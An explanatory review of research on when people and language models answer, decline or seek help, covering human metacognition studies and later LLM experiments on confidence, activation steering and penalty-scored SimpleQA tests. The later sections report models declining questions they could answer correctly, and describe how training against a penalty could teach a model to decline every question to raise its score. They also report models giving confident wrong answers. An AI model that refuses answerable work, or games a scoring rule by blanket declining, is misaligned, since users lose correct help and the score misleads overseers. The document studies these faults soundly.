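In 2002, Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer asked people to answer questions about dates and quantities with both a narrow range and a wide one, then let them choose which to report. People tended to report the narrow range when they were confident enough in it, and the wide one otherwise. If they had cared only about being right, they would always have chosen the wide range.

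The author's own calculation shows when a vaguer answer is the best choice. Suppose a precise answer has a 0.6 probability of being right and scores 1 point if it is, while a vaguer answer has a 0.9 probability of being right but scores only 0.6 points. Either answer loses L points if wrong, and declining scores 0. The expected score is 0.6 − 0.4L for the precise answer and 0.54 − 0.1L for the vaguer one. The precise answer is therefore best if L is below 0.2, declining is best if L is above 5.4, and the vaguer answer is best in between.

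People who know very little may be confident only in an answer too vague to be useful, such as that a battle took place "between 1200 and 1900". Ackerman and Goldsmith found in 2008 that people in this position often gave a more precise answer in which they had little confidence, apparently because an absurdly wide range seemed unacceptable. When "I don't know" was available, they could avoid giving either kind of answer.

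### Knowing that one does not know

In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, when someone's mind is blank, their best candidate answer is a wild guess, and they assess its probability of being correct as 0. The model explains why they decline to answer, but not how they decide whether to keep searching their memory first. That decision depends partly on the feeling of knowing, a sense that a fact is in memory although it has not come to mind.

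J. T. Hart introduced a way to test this feeling in 1965. He asked people general-knowledge questions and, when they could not recall an answer, asked whether they felt they knew it. They then took a multiple-choice test on the same questions. They did better on the questions whose answers they had felt they knew, so the feeling was somewhat accurate even when they could not recall the answer.

The feeling of knowing can also mislead, because people base it on cues rather than on the missing fact itself. One cue is how familiar the question seems. In studies that Koriat and Goldsmith review, showing people words from a question in advance strengthened their feeling of knowing even when it did not improve their memory of the answer. Someone who has often seen the initials PGGB might similarly feel about to remember what they stand for, even without ever having learned it. Another cue is how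 much comes to mind, whether or not it is correct. Koriat found in 1995 that when people failed to answer deceptive questions, a stronger feeling of knowing did not mean they were more likely to recognise the right answer later, and sometimes they were less likely to.

People can also say "I don't know" very quickly, which would be puzzling if they had to search their whole memory first. Glucksberg and McCloskey suggested in 1981 that people first check quickly for anything relevant. If they find nothing, they decline at once. If they find something, they take longer to decline because they have to work out whether it answers the question. In their experiments, participants learned sets of facts, some of which stated that a particular thing was unknown. Participants were slower to say "don't know" about those things than about things they had learned nothing about.

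Declining a question quickly leaves more time for others. *Opting Out as an Untapped Resource in Instructional Design* (Sidi and Ackerman, 2024) reports that people who must answer every problem spend the most time on those they expect to get wrong. There are early signs that the option to decline reduces this wasted effort, though Sidi and Ackerman also warn that people may decline too often and so hide partial knowledge.

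### Beyond students and trivia

Most of these results come from students answering short factual questions for stated rewards. The Haifa students were also guaranteed that they would not have to pay any losses, which weakened the tenfold penalty because anyone whose winnings had fallen to zero had nothing more to lose. Having to answer every question first also made students more cautious. In the second 1996 experiment, those students later used an average criterion of 0.75, compared with 0.56 for those who could skip questions from the start.

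Children can also become more accurate by withholding answers. In a study that Goldsmith and Koriat review, children aged 8 to 12 answered questions about a slide show of a family outing. Permission to withhold answers raised their accuracy from 68% to 81% but lowered the share of all questions they answered correctly by 5 points. A stronger incentive to be accurate raised accuracy to 88%. Older adults relied less than younger adults on their confidence when deciding what to report, and people with schizophrenia relied on it less than healthy participants did.

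Outside the laboratory, people usually have to judge for themselves how bad a wrong answer would be, and declining to answer may have social consequences. Children are often reluctant to say "I don't know". In one study, telling children aged 4 to 10 that it was an acceptable reply reduced their wrong answers to questions about events that had never happened. Adult witnesses may feel similar pressure. Goldsmith and Koriat suggest that direct questioning can lead witnesses to lower the level of confidence they require before answering, even when they are formally free to say they don't know.

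## What changes when people can look the answer up

Koriat and Goldsmith's students could either answer a question or leave it blank. Outside an exam room, most people can also look the answer up on a phone or ask somebody who is likely to know. Undorf, Livneh and Ackerman (2021) added the option of getting help in four experiments. Some of their participants could answer, get help or say "I don't know" on every question.

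### The questions and the payoffs

All the questions had numerical answers, such as the year of the first Nobel Prize or the number of keys on a piano. Participants answered with a range of a fixed width, for example ten years, and rated the chance that it contained the right value. They then clicked "Submit" or, depending on their group, "Get help" or "I don't know".

Participants gained 2 points for a right answer, lost 2 for a wrong one, and scored 0 for "I don't know". They lost 1 point for asking for help, but could then expect to see the question again at the end, with some assistance, and answer it for the same gain or loss of 2 points.

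The earlier calculation for searching applies here, with p as the chance that the first answer is right and s as the chance of being right after getting help. With these payoffs, getting help is better than declining only when s is above 0.75, and better than submitting the first answer only when s is more than 0.25 higher than p.

Someone who is 40% sure and expects help to raise their confidence to 80% should therefore ask for help, which gains them 0.2 points on average. If help would raise their confidence only to 70%, they should say "I don't know". Someone who is already 70% sure should submit their answer even if help would make them 90% sure, because submitting is worth 0.8 points on average and asking for help is worth 0.6.

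Participants had to give a first answer before choosing, so the researchers could assess the answers that participants held back. Koriat and Goldsmith had found that a procedure like this can make people more cautious. *It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) reports a pilot that checked for this effect in 126 people solving word analogies. Those who had to answer first opted out about as often as those who didn't.

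### How closely people followed their confidence

In the first experiment, at the Technion in Haifa, 27 students could ask for help and another 27 could answer "I don't know". Asking for help turned the question into a multiple-choice one with four ranges, one of them correct. The two groups used their extra option about equally often, mostly when their confidence was low. But the help group was less consistent, because confidence levels overlapped more between the answers students submitted and those they sought help with.

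To measure consistency, the researchers used a correlation that compares each answer a person submitted with each one they held back. Its absolute value is 1 if the person was always more confident in the submitted answer, and 0 if confidence made no difference. The correlation was weaker for help than for "I don't know", but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Experiment 2a divided 97 students into four groups. One group had to submit an answer to every question, one could submit or decline, one could submit or get help, and one had all three options. Students asked for help less often than they declined, and their confidence predicted requests for help much less well than it predicted declining. In the group with all three options, the correlation between confidence and asking for help was not reliably different from zero.

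The option to decline made students' submitted answers more accurate than those of the group that had to submit every answer, but the option to get help did not. Students with all three options said "I don't know" less often than those who could only submit or decline, but they asked for help about as often as those who could not decline. Students therefore seem to have asked for help on some questions they would otherwise have declined.

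Experiment 2b repeated this online with about 180 people and paid them a penny a point. Confidence was again linked less strongly to using help than to declining. Declining clearly improved the accuracy of submitted answers, while the improvement from help could have been due to chance. This time, people with all three options used both help and "I don't know" less than people who had only one of those two.

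Four ranges are not much use to someone with no idea of the answer, which might have put people off asking. In Experiment 3, help therefore consisted of an answer that supposedly came from an earlier participant who had outscored 80% of the others. Ackerman later reanalysed this experiment and gives these averages for its 212 participants:

| Options | First answers right | Answers held back | Submitted answers right |
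|---|---|---|---|
| Submit only | 45.8% | none | 45.8% |
| Submit or decline | 48.9% | 40.6% | 64.7% |
| Submit or get help | 53.8% | 17.1% | 60.0% |
| All three | 49.5% | 38.9% | 63.7% |

The correlation between people's confidence and their choice to submit an answer was 0.89 in the group that could decline and 0.70 in the group that could get help. Leaving ties aside, a person's submitted answer had higher confidence than one they held back about 95% of the time in the first group and 85% in the second.

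Undorf and colleagues report that the option to ask for help and the option to decline both improved the accuracy of submitted answers in this experiment. The table suggests that help improved accuracy by less than the comparison with the submit-only group implies, because the help group's first answers were already 8 percentage points more accurate than the submit-only group's before any were withheld. Choosing which answers to submit raised accuracy by about 6 points in the help group and about 16 points in the group that could decline.

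### Whether the weak link is a mistake

Undorf and colleagues suggest that people ask for help partly for reasons other than accuracy. They may be curious, want to give an informative answer, or want to check what they know. They may avoid asking to save time, to feel independent, or because failing after help would be worse than failing without it.

These are plausible reasons, but even a person who cared only about points would not decide whether to ask for help by confidence alone, because the value of help depends on s as well as p. With the multiple-choice help, someone who had no idea of the answer would have a 1 in 4 chance of being right after asking. Help would then be worth −2 points, the same as submitting an answer certain to be wrong, while "I don't know" would score 0. Someone who half remembers the answer and would recognise the right range has much more to gain from help.

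Help of this kind is therefore best for questions in the middle of the confidence scale. An ideal player would submit answers when more confident than this and decline most questions when less confident. Even for this player, comparing requests for help with all other replies would show only a weak link with confidence, because the other replies include both high- and low-confidence ones. In Experiments 2a and 3, the groups with all three options behaved somewhat like this player. On average, they were most confident in the answers they submitted, less confident when they asked for help, and least confident when they declined.

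The weak link in Experiment 3 is harder to explain, because another person's answer doesn't become less useful when the participant knows less. A single confidence cut-off should have worked well for the group that could only submit or get help. However, questions may differ in how likely the other person is to know the answer, and a participant might reasonably save the request for a question that a well-read stranger could answer.

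People also asked for help much less often than they declined, which the instructions may partly explain. Participants were told that the helper had beaten 80% of earlier participants, but not how often the helper was right. The submit-only group averaged 45.8% correct, with a standard deviation of 17.2 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone who just beats 80% of the group is right about 60% of the time, and an average member of the top fifth about 70%. Both are below the 75% accuracy at which asking for help becomes better than declining.

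In fact, the answer shown always contained the right value, so anyone who copied it would have made a net gain of 1 penny per request. An average participant in the group that could decline did so on about 13 of the 33 questions, and would have been about 13p better off with help on all of them. But participants could not have known this when they chose. (The totals that Ackerman reports for the help group seem to leave out what it earned after receiving help, so they don't show which group really did best.)

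Embarrassment at admitting ignorance is probably not the main reason people made so few requests. In another of Ackerman's experiments, one group could opt out of a question by clicking "I don't know" and another by clicking a button that described opting out as skipping. If people disliked admitting ignorance, the second group should have opted out more often, but the rates were 12.8% and 14.8%, which are not reliably different. People might still feel differently about taking an answer from someone else.

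The reanalysis also looked at how long people thought before giving up. Ackerman proposes that people keep thinking until they are confident enough to submit an answer, too unsure to see any hope of improving it, or out of time. In Experiment 3, confidence in withheld answers averaged between 30% and 34% in every group and did not depend on thinking time. The groups also did not differ reliably in thinking time, so the prospect of help did not make people try less hard to remember. That may be because they had to give a first answer anyway, which people don't have to do before using a search engine.

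### Price, odds and an audience

The decision rule in these calculations requires people to weigh the chance that help will work. *Do learners declining to seek help conform to rational principles?* (Miranda Lery Santos, Tricot and Bonnefon, 2019) tested whether they do. In the first experiment, 51 students in Toulouse worked through nine mathematics exercises worth 200 points each. A hint that gave part of the solution carried a penalty of 0, 100 or 150 points. The screen also showed the chance that a requested hint would appear, which was one in three, two in three or certain.

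Students asked for 61% of the free hints and 28% of those that required them to give up points. Whether they had to give up 100 or 150 points made little difference, and the stated chance of getting the hint had no detectable effect.

The chance of getting a hint should have affected whether people paid for it. A hint was worth at most 200 points, if it guaranteed a right answer to an otherwise hopeless exercise. A one in three chance of a hint was therefore worth at most 67 points, less than either price. A two in three chance was worth at most 133, which could justify paying 100 but not 150. Half of the six combinations with a price were therefore never worth buying.

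Two features of the experiment may explain why the students seemed to ignore the odds. The software always gave the hint, whatever chance it had stated, so students who asked a few times could have stopped believing the numbers. Students also exchanged their points for vouchers of €10, €15 or €20, and 43 of the 51 ended up with the smallest, so wasting a few points may not have changed which voucher they got.

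In a second experiment, reading a hint took up to a minute, during which the clock either stopped or kept running. The 50 students asked for 65% of the hints that stopped the clock and 59% of those that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The stated odds again made no difference. Miranda Lery Santos and colleagues suspect that the scoring, in which each right answer was worth less as time went on, was too complicated for people to use.

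In the third experiment, 105 psychology students answered eight multiple-choice questions about statistics. They could ask for help without penalty, and it removed one of the three wrong options. Students working alone asked for help on 51% of questions. When a stranger introduced as a graduate student in statistics sat and watched, the figure fell to 36%. Removing a wrong option cannot lower the chance of being right, so students who wanted points had no reason to refuse help. Only 40% of the answers were right, so students must have turned down help on some questions that they then got wrong.

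A web search is free and usually private, so it avoids the two things that clearly put these students off. Their apparent neglect of the odds is more worrying, because the chance of finding an answer on the web ranges from near certainty to nil. But a percentage on a screen differs from a person's own sense of whether an answer can be found. In 2016, Risko, Ferguson and McLean named this sense the "feeling of findability" and studied it alongside the feeling of knowing.

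People's sense of whether they will remember an answer can differ from their sense of whether they could look it up. Someone may be sure that they never learned the population of Malta but also sure that a search would find it in seconds. They may feel that they are about to remember the name of a childhood neighbour's dog, which no search engine will have. It makes sense to search for the population and to keep trying to remember the dog's name, even though neither answer comes to mind at first.

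### Having the internet within reach

In a 2015 experiment, Ferguson, McLean and Risko tested whether internet access changes what people claim to know. About 100 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France, or said that they didn't know. According to the University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know*, people with access were about 5% more likely to say that they didn't know and, at least in some conditions, reported a weaker feeling of knowing. They gave fewer correct answers from memory, but a larger share of their answers was correct, as usually happens when people need to be more confident before they answer.

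The two conditions differed both in internet access and in what happened after people said they didn't know an answer. Risko explains in *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions* that people without access moved on, whereas people with access had to look the answer up.

People should need more confidence to answer from memory when they can search instead, so the direction of the result is unsurprising. The 5% difference looks small, since most trivia is easy to find. The compulsory search may have reduced the difference, because anyone who wanted to finish early had a reason to claim to know the answer. The experiment can't show what people do when they have a phone and can choose whether to use it.

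The weaker feeling of knowing is more surprising, because an internet connection doesn't remove anything from memory. Taken at face value, this result means access affected people's monitoring as well as the criterion they set. Ferguson and colleagues found that the weaker feeling accounted for only some of the extra "don't know" responses. Risko suggests that finding out an answer is rewarding, which may make people less keen to offer a doubtful one. According to the university's statement, being wrong may also seem less acceptable when the right answer is a few clicks away.

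Undorf and colleagues found no similar drop in confidence among people who could get help, but their participants were rating an answer they had just typed, and the help came only at the end. Ferguson and colleagues asked people whether they felt they had the answer in memory, immediately before a search. A vague feeling is probably easier to change than a judgement about a specific answer, but nobody has compared the two within one of these experiments.

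Grdić (2020) replicated the experiment in a master's thesis at the University of Rijeka, Croatia, *Kako dostupnost Interneta utječe na procjene vlastitog znanja?* ("How does internet access affect judgements of one's own knowledge?"). Grdić gave 81 psychology undergraduates 44 questions about psychology and 44 trivia questions. Contrary to the original result, those who could use the internet were more willing to answer the psychology questions from their own knowledge than those who could not. Access made no difference on the trivia questions, which are closer to those in the original experiment.

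The students with access were also more confident in their answers, and more of their answers were right overall. But compared with the students without access, they gave more wrong answers to the psychology questions and fewer to the trivia questions. They may have been too willing to answer questions in their own subject, perhaps because psychology students don't like to admit ignorance of psychology, but that is only a guess, since the experiment had just 81 participants from one department. Together, the two experiments give little reason to believe that internet access generally makes people more reluctant to answer, although it may do so where a search follows automatically.

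### What searching does to later judgements

Searching can also affect how people judge their own knowledge afterwards. In 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported nine experiments on explanations, such as how a zip works. People who had just searched for explanations online rated their ability to explain unrelated subjects more highly than people who had not searched. The search had taught them nothing about those subjects, so the researchers concluded that people were mistaking access to information for their own understanding.

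Ward found something similar for facts in eight experiments published in 2021. People who had used Google to answer general-knowledge questions expected to do better on a later test without the internet than people who had relied on memory. Their confidence was misplaced, because the test would measure only their own knowledge. Ward suggests that online search is so fast that people don't notice where their own knowledge ends.

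This finding can be consistent with the weaker feeling of knowing in Ferguson and colleagues' experiment, because the two concern different moments. People may feel that they know less when they face a particular question and can search for the answer, yet still rate their knowledge in general more highly after several successful searches. If both effects are real, the habit of searching does most harm when the internet connection fails, because people then overestimate p and answer questions that they should decline.

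Grdić also asked students to rate their knowledge of psychology and trivia before and after the questions, and found no significant effect of internet access on the ratings. This is weak evidence against the inflated self-ratings that Fisher and Ward describe, since the study was small and mainly about willingness to answer.

An older claim is that people remember less when they expect to be able to look things up. In 2011, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner had people type trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save the statements recalled fewer of them later than those who believed it would erase them. In another experiment, people remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself.

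The evidence for these effects is uneven. Sparrow and colleagues also reported that hard questions bring words such as "Google" to mind, a finding Risko cites as one of the ideas behind the 2015 experiment. Camerer and colleagues failed to replicate that finding in 2018, when they repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The saving effect has held up better. Schooler and Storm reported in 2021 that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information, but only if they had reason to think the saving was reliable. Using memory this way is sensible if the computer does keep the information.

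### When the outside source is an AI assistant

A search engine returns pages that the person still has to read and compare. An assistant usually returns a finished answer, which saves time but leaves fewer clues that a search has failed. In a related 2025 study, Fernandes and colleagues gave about 250 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and let them use ChatGPT. These participants scored about 3 points higher than people who had taken the test without it, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. They all had the assistant and had to answer, so the experiment doesn't show when people would choose to consult one or decline to answer.

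Steyvers and colleagues (2025) studied how well people judge models' answers. People who read the models' usual explanations thought the answers were right more often than they were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The gap between people's confidence and the answers' accuracy narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to express as much doubt as the model's own probabilities implied.

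## How models without search decide whether to answer

A language model without a search tool can only answer from memory or decline. To choose well, it needs an internal signal of how likely its answer is to be right, and that signal has to affect what it does. *Language models (mostly) know what they know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) offers evidence of such a signal, and Kalai and colleagues cite it to support the claim that models that have only been pretrained are fairly well calibrated. But a signal that researchers can measure might have no influence on whether the model declines.

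In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for that influence in multiple-choice experiments with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They asked the models to answer with only a number, without reasoning first. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions.

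### Confidence when a model has to answer

The questions came from SimpleQA. Another model wrote three wrong options for each, one of them similar to the right answer. In the first phase, the four models had to choose an option for each of 1,000 questions. GPT-4o got 63.7% right and the others between 55.1% and 67.7%, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

Kumaran and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the option it chose. These probabilities were too high, so the researchers scaled them down to match accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 questions. DeepSeek needed by far the largest correction. Like relabelling Cara's confidence in the earlier example, the scaling improves calibration but does little to improve resolution.

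By one measure, resolution was good. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.90 for GPT-4o, 0.89 for Qwen, 0.83 for DeepSeek and 0.81 for Gemma. A model with no resolution would score 0.5. But these figures appear to come from the calibration questions, and the paper elsewhere gives a much lower 0.62 for Gemma.

### Adding the option to decline

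In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with declining added as a fifth choice. Every question had a correct option, but the prompt warned that some might not and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

Confidence from the first phase predicted which questions a model would decline in the second. For GPT-4o, an extra 0.1 of confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues also considered the effects of the question's general difficulty, its topic and wording, and the amount of Wikipedia content about it. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these.

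The models differ widely in the confidence they need before they answer. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%, DeepSeek at 74% and Gemma at 38%. However, the coefficients printed for GPT-4o's confidence alone imply 56% rather than 77%.

The table shows how the option to decline changed their results. The last two columns are calculated from the others. The calculation for the final column relies on the assumption that any answer right in the second phase was also right in the first.

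| Model | Right when it had to answer | Declined when it could | Right when it could decline | Share of given answers that were right | Share of withheld answers that had been right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 30.0% | 69% | 60% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 13.8% | 77% | 66% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 40.1% | 71% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 41.6% | 57% | 50% |

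The models were poor at choosing which answers to withhold. GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, yet the answers it gave were only about 9 percentage points more accurate than the ones it withheld. If its resolution on these questions really was 0.90, and it had declined the same number of questions, starting with those it was least confident about, roughly 94% of its remaining answers should have been right. This estimate assumes that confidence in right and wrong answers forms two overlapping bell curves, as in Higham's account. Confidence predicted declining better than anything else Kumaran and colleagues tried, but left most of the variation unexplained.

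One reason may be that the models also relied on a worse signal. In a separate step, the researchers showed each model its own first-phase answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did, and the two measures were only loosely correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Even so, the ratings helped predict declining in all four models after the researchers controlled for the probabilities.

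The prompt may also have led the model to doubt the options themselves. In one of the paper's example questions, about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the option marked correct is "Michael Sugeno", but the winner was Michio Sugeno. A model that knew this could reasonably have concluded that none of the options was right.

### Changing confidence from inside

To test if Gemma's confidence affects whether it declines to answer, or is only correlated with it, Kumaran and colleagues altered the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each of its layers. They subtracted Gemma's average activations on 25 questions it had answered correctly with low confidence from its average activations on 25 it had answered correctly with high confidence. Because Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, the difference should reflect confidence and not correctness.

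They then used a technique called activation steering, adding this difference to Gemma's activations or subtracting it while the model responded to 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Steering changed the activations by at most about 6% of their usual size.

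This is good evidence that the internal state causes declining, but weaker evidence that the state is an estimate of the chance of being right. The researchers chose the 50 questions by the gap between Gemma's confidence in its best option and the probability it gave to declining, so the high- and low-confidence groups differed in both. The high-confidence group had an average confidence of 0.64 and an average probability of declining of 0.12, compared with 0.29 and 0.27 in the low-confidence group. Steering may therefore have partly pushed Gemma towards or away from the "decline" option itself.

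Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect came from shifting confidence between declining and the real answers, and 26% from a change in how Gemma acted on a given level of confidence. But their measure of the confidence shift includes the probability of choosing to decline. A fall in that probability leads to less declining almost by definition, so the 67% is weak evidence about how the mechanism works.

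Steering also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Moving from the strongest push toward low confidence to the strongest push toward high confidence raised the share of questions Gemma answered from 33.5% to 93%, while the accuracy of its answers fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. The extra answers must therefore have been right about half the time, not much less often than the rest. A simple statistical readout of Gemma's activations just before it answered was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than its ordinary confidence was, so Gemma doesn't seem to have had better information that it failed to use.

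### Following an instructed threshold

In the final phase, the researchers prompted each model to silently rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and answer only if the rating was above a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. Otherwise, the model was to output "5" to ask an all-knowing model for advice. The prompt mentioned no penalty for asking, so a model that believed this help was available had reason to ask often.

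The models declined more as the threshold rose, and their confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they declined. In GPT-4o, the threshold and confidence had almost equal effects. But the models did not follow the threshold exactly. At a confidence of 80%, a model that followed it exactly would switch from answering to declining when the threshold passed 80%. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a threshold of 46%, Gemma at 54% and DeepSeek at 76%. The figures for Gemma and DeepSeek ignore question difficulty. For a question of average difficulty, the paper's coefficients give about 62% for Gemma and 97% for DeepSeek, which would make DeepSeek too ready to answer. Each ten-point increase in the threshold made GPT-4o's answers only about 1.1 points more accurate.

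Gemma's results depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the instruction. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. The paraphrases kept the original meaning, so Gemma must have had confidence information under the first prompt but didn't use it.

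### Recognising a name

An account that Anthropic published in March 2025 suggests one way a model might come to decline a question. Its researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by identifying "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and tracing how they strengthen or suppress one another. They found that Claude declines by default, which Anthropic describes as counter-intuitive. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the full paper, reports that whether the model answers a factual question or says it doesn't know depends on mechanisms that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

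A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for a known name, which suppress the "can't answer" pathway and let the model reply. An unfamiliar name leaves the pathway active, so the model declines. This can go wrong because the model may recognise a name without knowing the fact that the question asks for. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher whose name may be familiar enough to stop the model from declining. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* also reports that recognition sometimes overrides the default of declining when it shouldn't.

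Familiar words in a question can similarly give people a false feeling of knowing the answer. If the account is right, models should give false answers especially often about moderately famous people, whose names appear often in the training text but whose birthdays and minor publications do not.

The account is harder to apply to PGGB. Those initials must be rare in ordinary text, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented an expansion for them. Perhaps the form of an acronym question is familiar enough to keep the model from declining, or perhaps the newer model works differently. Anthropic's evidence comes from worked examples in a single model, which can show that such a pathway exists but not how many false answers it explains.

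The familiar-name pathway may also be different from the confidence that Kumaran and colleagues measured. They found almost no trace of that confidence in Gemma at the end of the question, before the model had read the options, although it should already have been able to recognise a name by then. Both findings may be correct, because the two studies used different models and confidence in one of four options depends on the other three. A model could recognise a name first and assess a particular answer later, and either step could lead it to decline.

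### Telling a model what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues tested whether stronger models adjust when the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer. In February 2026, they gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, without answer choices, to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The prompts offered 0, 50, 75 or 90% credit for declining, equivalent to penalties of L = 0, 1, 3 or 9.

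The table combines their results for the ordinary questions, which mentioned no scoring, with scores at L = 1 in points per 100 questions. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from rounded scores, so they could be off by one or two percentage points.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty not stated | Score, penalty stated | Score, penalty stated, with consistency check |
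|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 7 | 14 | 17 |

All four models scored higher when they knew the penalty. With one exception, they also declined more each time the credit for declining rose. But they still declined too rarely at L = 3 and L = 9, where all four scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

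A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. Gemini got by far the most questions right in this experiment, but its score was still negative at both values of L. Storing more facts raises a model's score, but it isn't enough to make the model withhold its wrong answers.

The consistency check in the last column is a simple remedy. The model answers the question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one; otherwise it declines. This works because invented details tend to change from one attempt to the next, as they did when an open-source model gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. The check can't catch an error that the model repeats, and it requires two answers and a comparison for every question.

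On the ordinary questions, the check cut Gemini's wrong answers from about 28% to 9% and GPT-5's from about 44% to 14%. It also lowered the share of right answers, from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including L = 0, where Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

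The check also shows that the models had information about their own reliability that their single answers didn't reflect, because it would have raised their scores without giving them any new facts. From the rounded figures, Gemini would have scored about −13 at L = 3 on the ordinary questions without the check and about +34 with it. GPT-5 would have gone from about −83 to roughly zero.

On the ordinary questions, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But when Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers would earn credit, and so to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, while o4-mini's was 20.2%. The ordinary test had therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order even by how much they knew, because its scores also depended on how willing they were to guess.

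These four larger models all date from 2025, so the scores don't show how well later models handle a stated penalty. SimpleQA also contains only questions with known answers, whereas AbstentionBench tests whether models decline unanswerable questions.

### Declining too much

A model can also withhold answers that it knows. Kumaran and colleagues found this fault using SimpleQA questions, while Kalai and colleagues, also using SimpleQA questions, found the opposite fault of answering without knowing the answer. The two experiments used different models, prompts and answer formats, so it is hard to say which of these explains the different results. Gemma's response to the paraphrased prompts suggests that wording alone can have a large effect.

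The harm from declining depends on how often the withheld answers would have been right. When GPT-5-mini had to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 and got about 6 more right. Only about 9% of the answers it had withheld were right, so declining was better for any L above about 0.1. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the ordinary questions, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess. Roughly a quarter of its withheld answers were therefore right, still too few to make them worth giving at L = 1.

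The answers withheld in Kumaran and colleagues' second phase were right much more often, at about 60% for GPT-4o and 66% for DeepSeek when the models were forced to choose. Declining to give them improves the score only if L is above about 1.5 for GPT-4o and 1.9 for DeepSeek. That might be sensible for someone checking a drug dose, but someone collecting quiz questions would lose more than half of what GPT-4o could offer and four-fifths of what DeepSeek could. The loss in ordinary use is probably smaller, because choosing from options made it easier to be right than typing an answer would have. A hedged answer would also often be more useful to the user than none.

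Developers can train a model to decline more, and Kumaran and colleagues mention two methods. Tjandra and colleagues train a model to decline using a measure of how much the meaning of its answers varies between attempts. Chuang and colleagues train a model to produce special tokens that express its confidence. Whether such training makes a model decline needlessly depends on both the model's resolution and the penalty it learns from.

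GPT-4o's second-phase results show why. Suppose a developer scored these results at L = 3 and trained the model to raise its score. With 30.0% of its answers right and 13.4% wrong, the model would start at about −10 points per 100 questions. It could improve by learning to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but it could also reach zero by declining every question, which is much easier to learn. The training would then eliminate the right answers along with the wrong ones.

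A smaller penalty avoids that outcome but allows more false answers. At L = 1, the same results earn about 17 points, while answering every question earns about 27, so training would push GPT-4o to decline less. Neither penalty fixes the poor sorting that causes the problem. Kalai and colleagues recommend testing models at several stated penalties. Varying the penalty in training too would at least discourage a model from learning one level of caution for every question, but the model would still need good enough resolution to select which answers to withhold as the penalty rises.

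## Reasoning towards an answer one does not remember

Someone who can't remember an answer or look it up may still be able to work it out. Their chances depend largely on the question, because related knowledge narrows some answers down closely but barely narrows others.

### What inference can supply

Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975), in *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, studied how people answer geography questions when their knowledge has gaps. They asked one person how many piano tuners New York City had. The person thought New Haven had three or four tuners for about 300,000 people, or roughly one per 100,000. New York had about 7 million people, so at that rate it would have 70 tuners. The person then lowered the figure a little and answered "50 or 60", perhaps because New Haven seemed more musical for its size. An estimate like this could easily be wrong by a factor of two,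 but it rules out 5 and 5,000.

Some facts follow from others. A person who knows that São Paulo is in Brazil can say that it isn't in Chile without having learned that separately. Even this inference relies on the assumption that a place name refers to only one place. One person in the study said that Philadelphia was not in New Jersey because it was in Pennsylvania. By the same reasoning, someone would wrongly conclude that there is no Philadelphia in Mississippi.

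Inference helps less with arbitrary dates and names. For example, it can establish that the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington after the hall opened and before today. If that left 50 equally likely years, the best guess would have a 2% chance of being right, far below the 50% threshold for answering when L = 1. "Some time in the past 50 years" would be safe but useless. More thought about Pennington's career would hardly help, since halls of fame often honour people long after their deaths. Thinking may still help to recall the date if it is in memory, but that is not inference.

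### Inference from lack of knowledge

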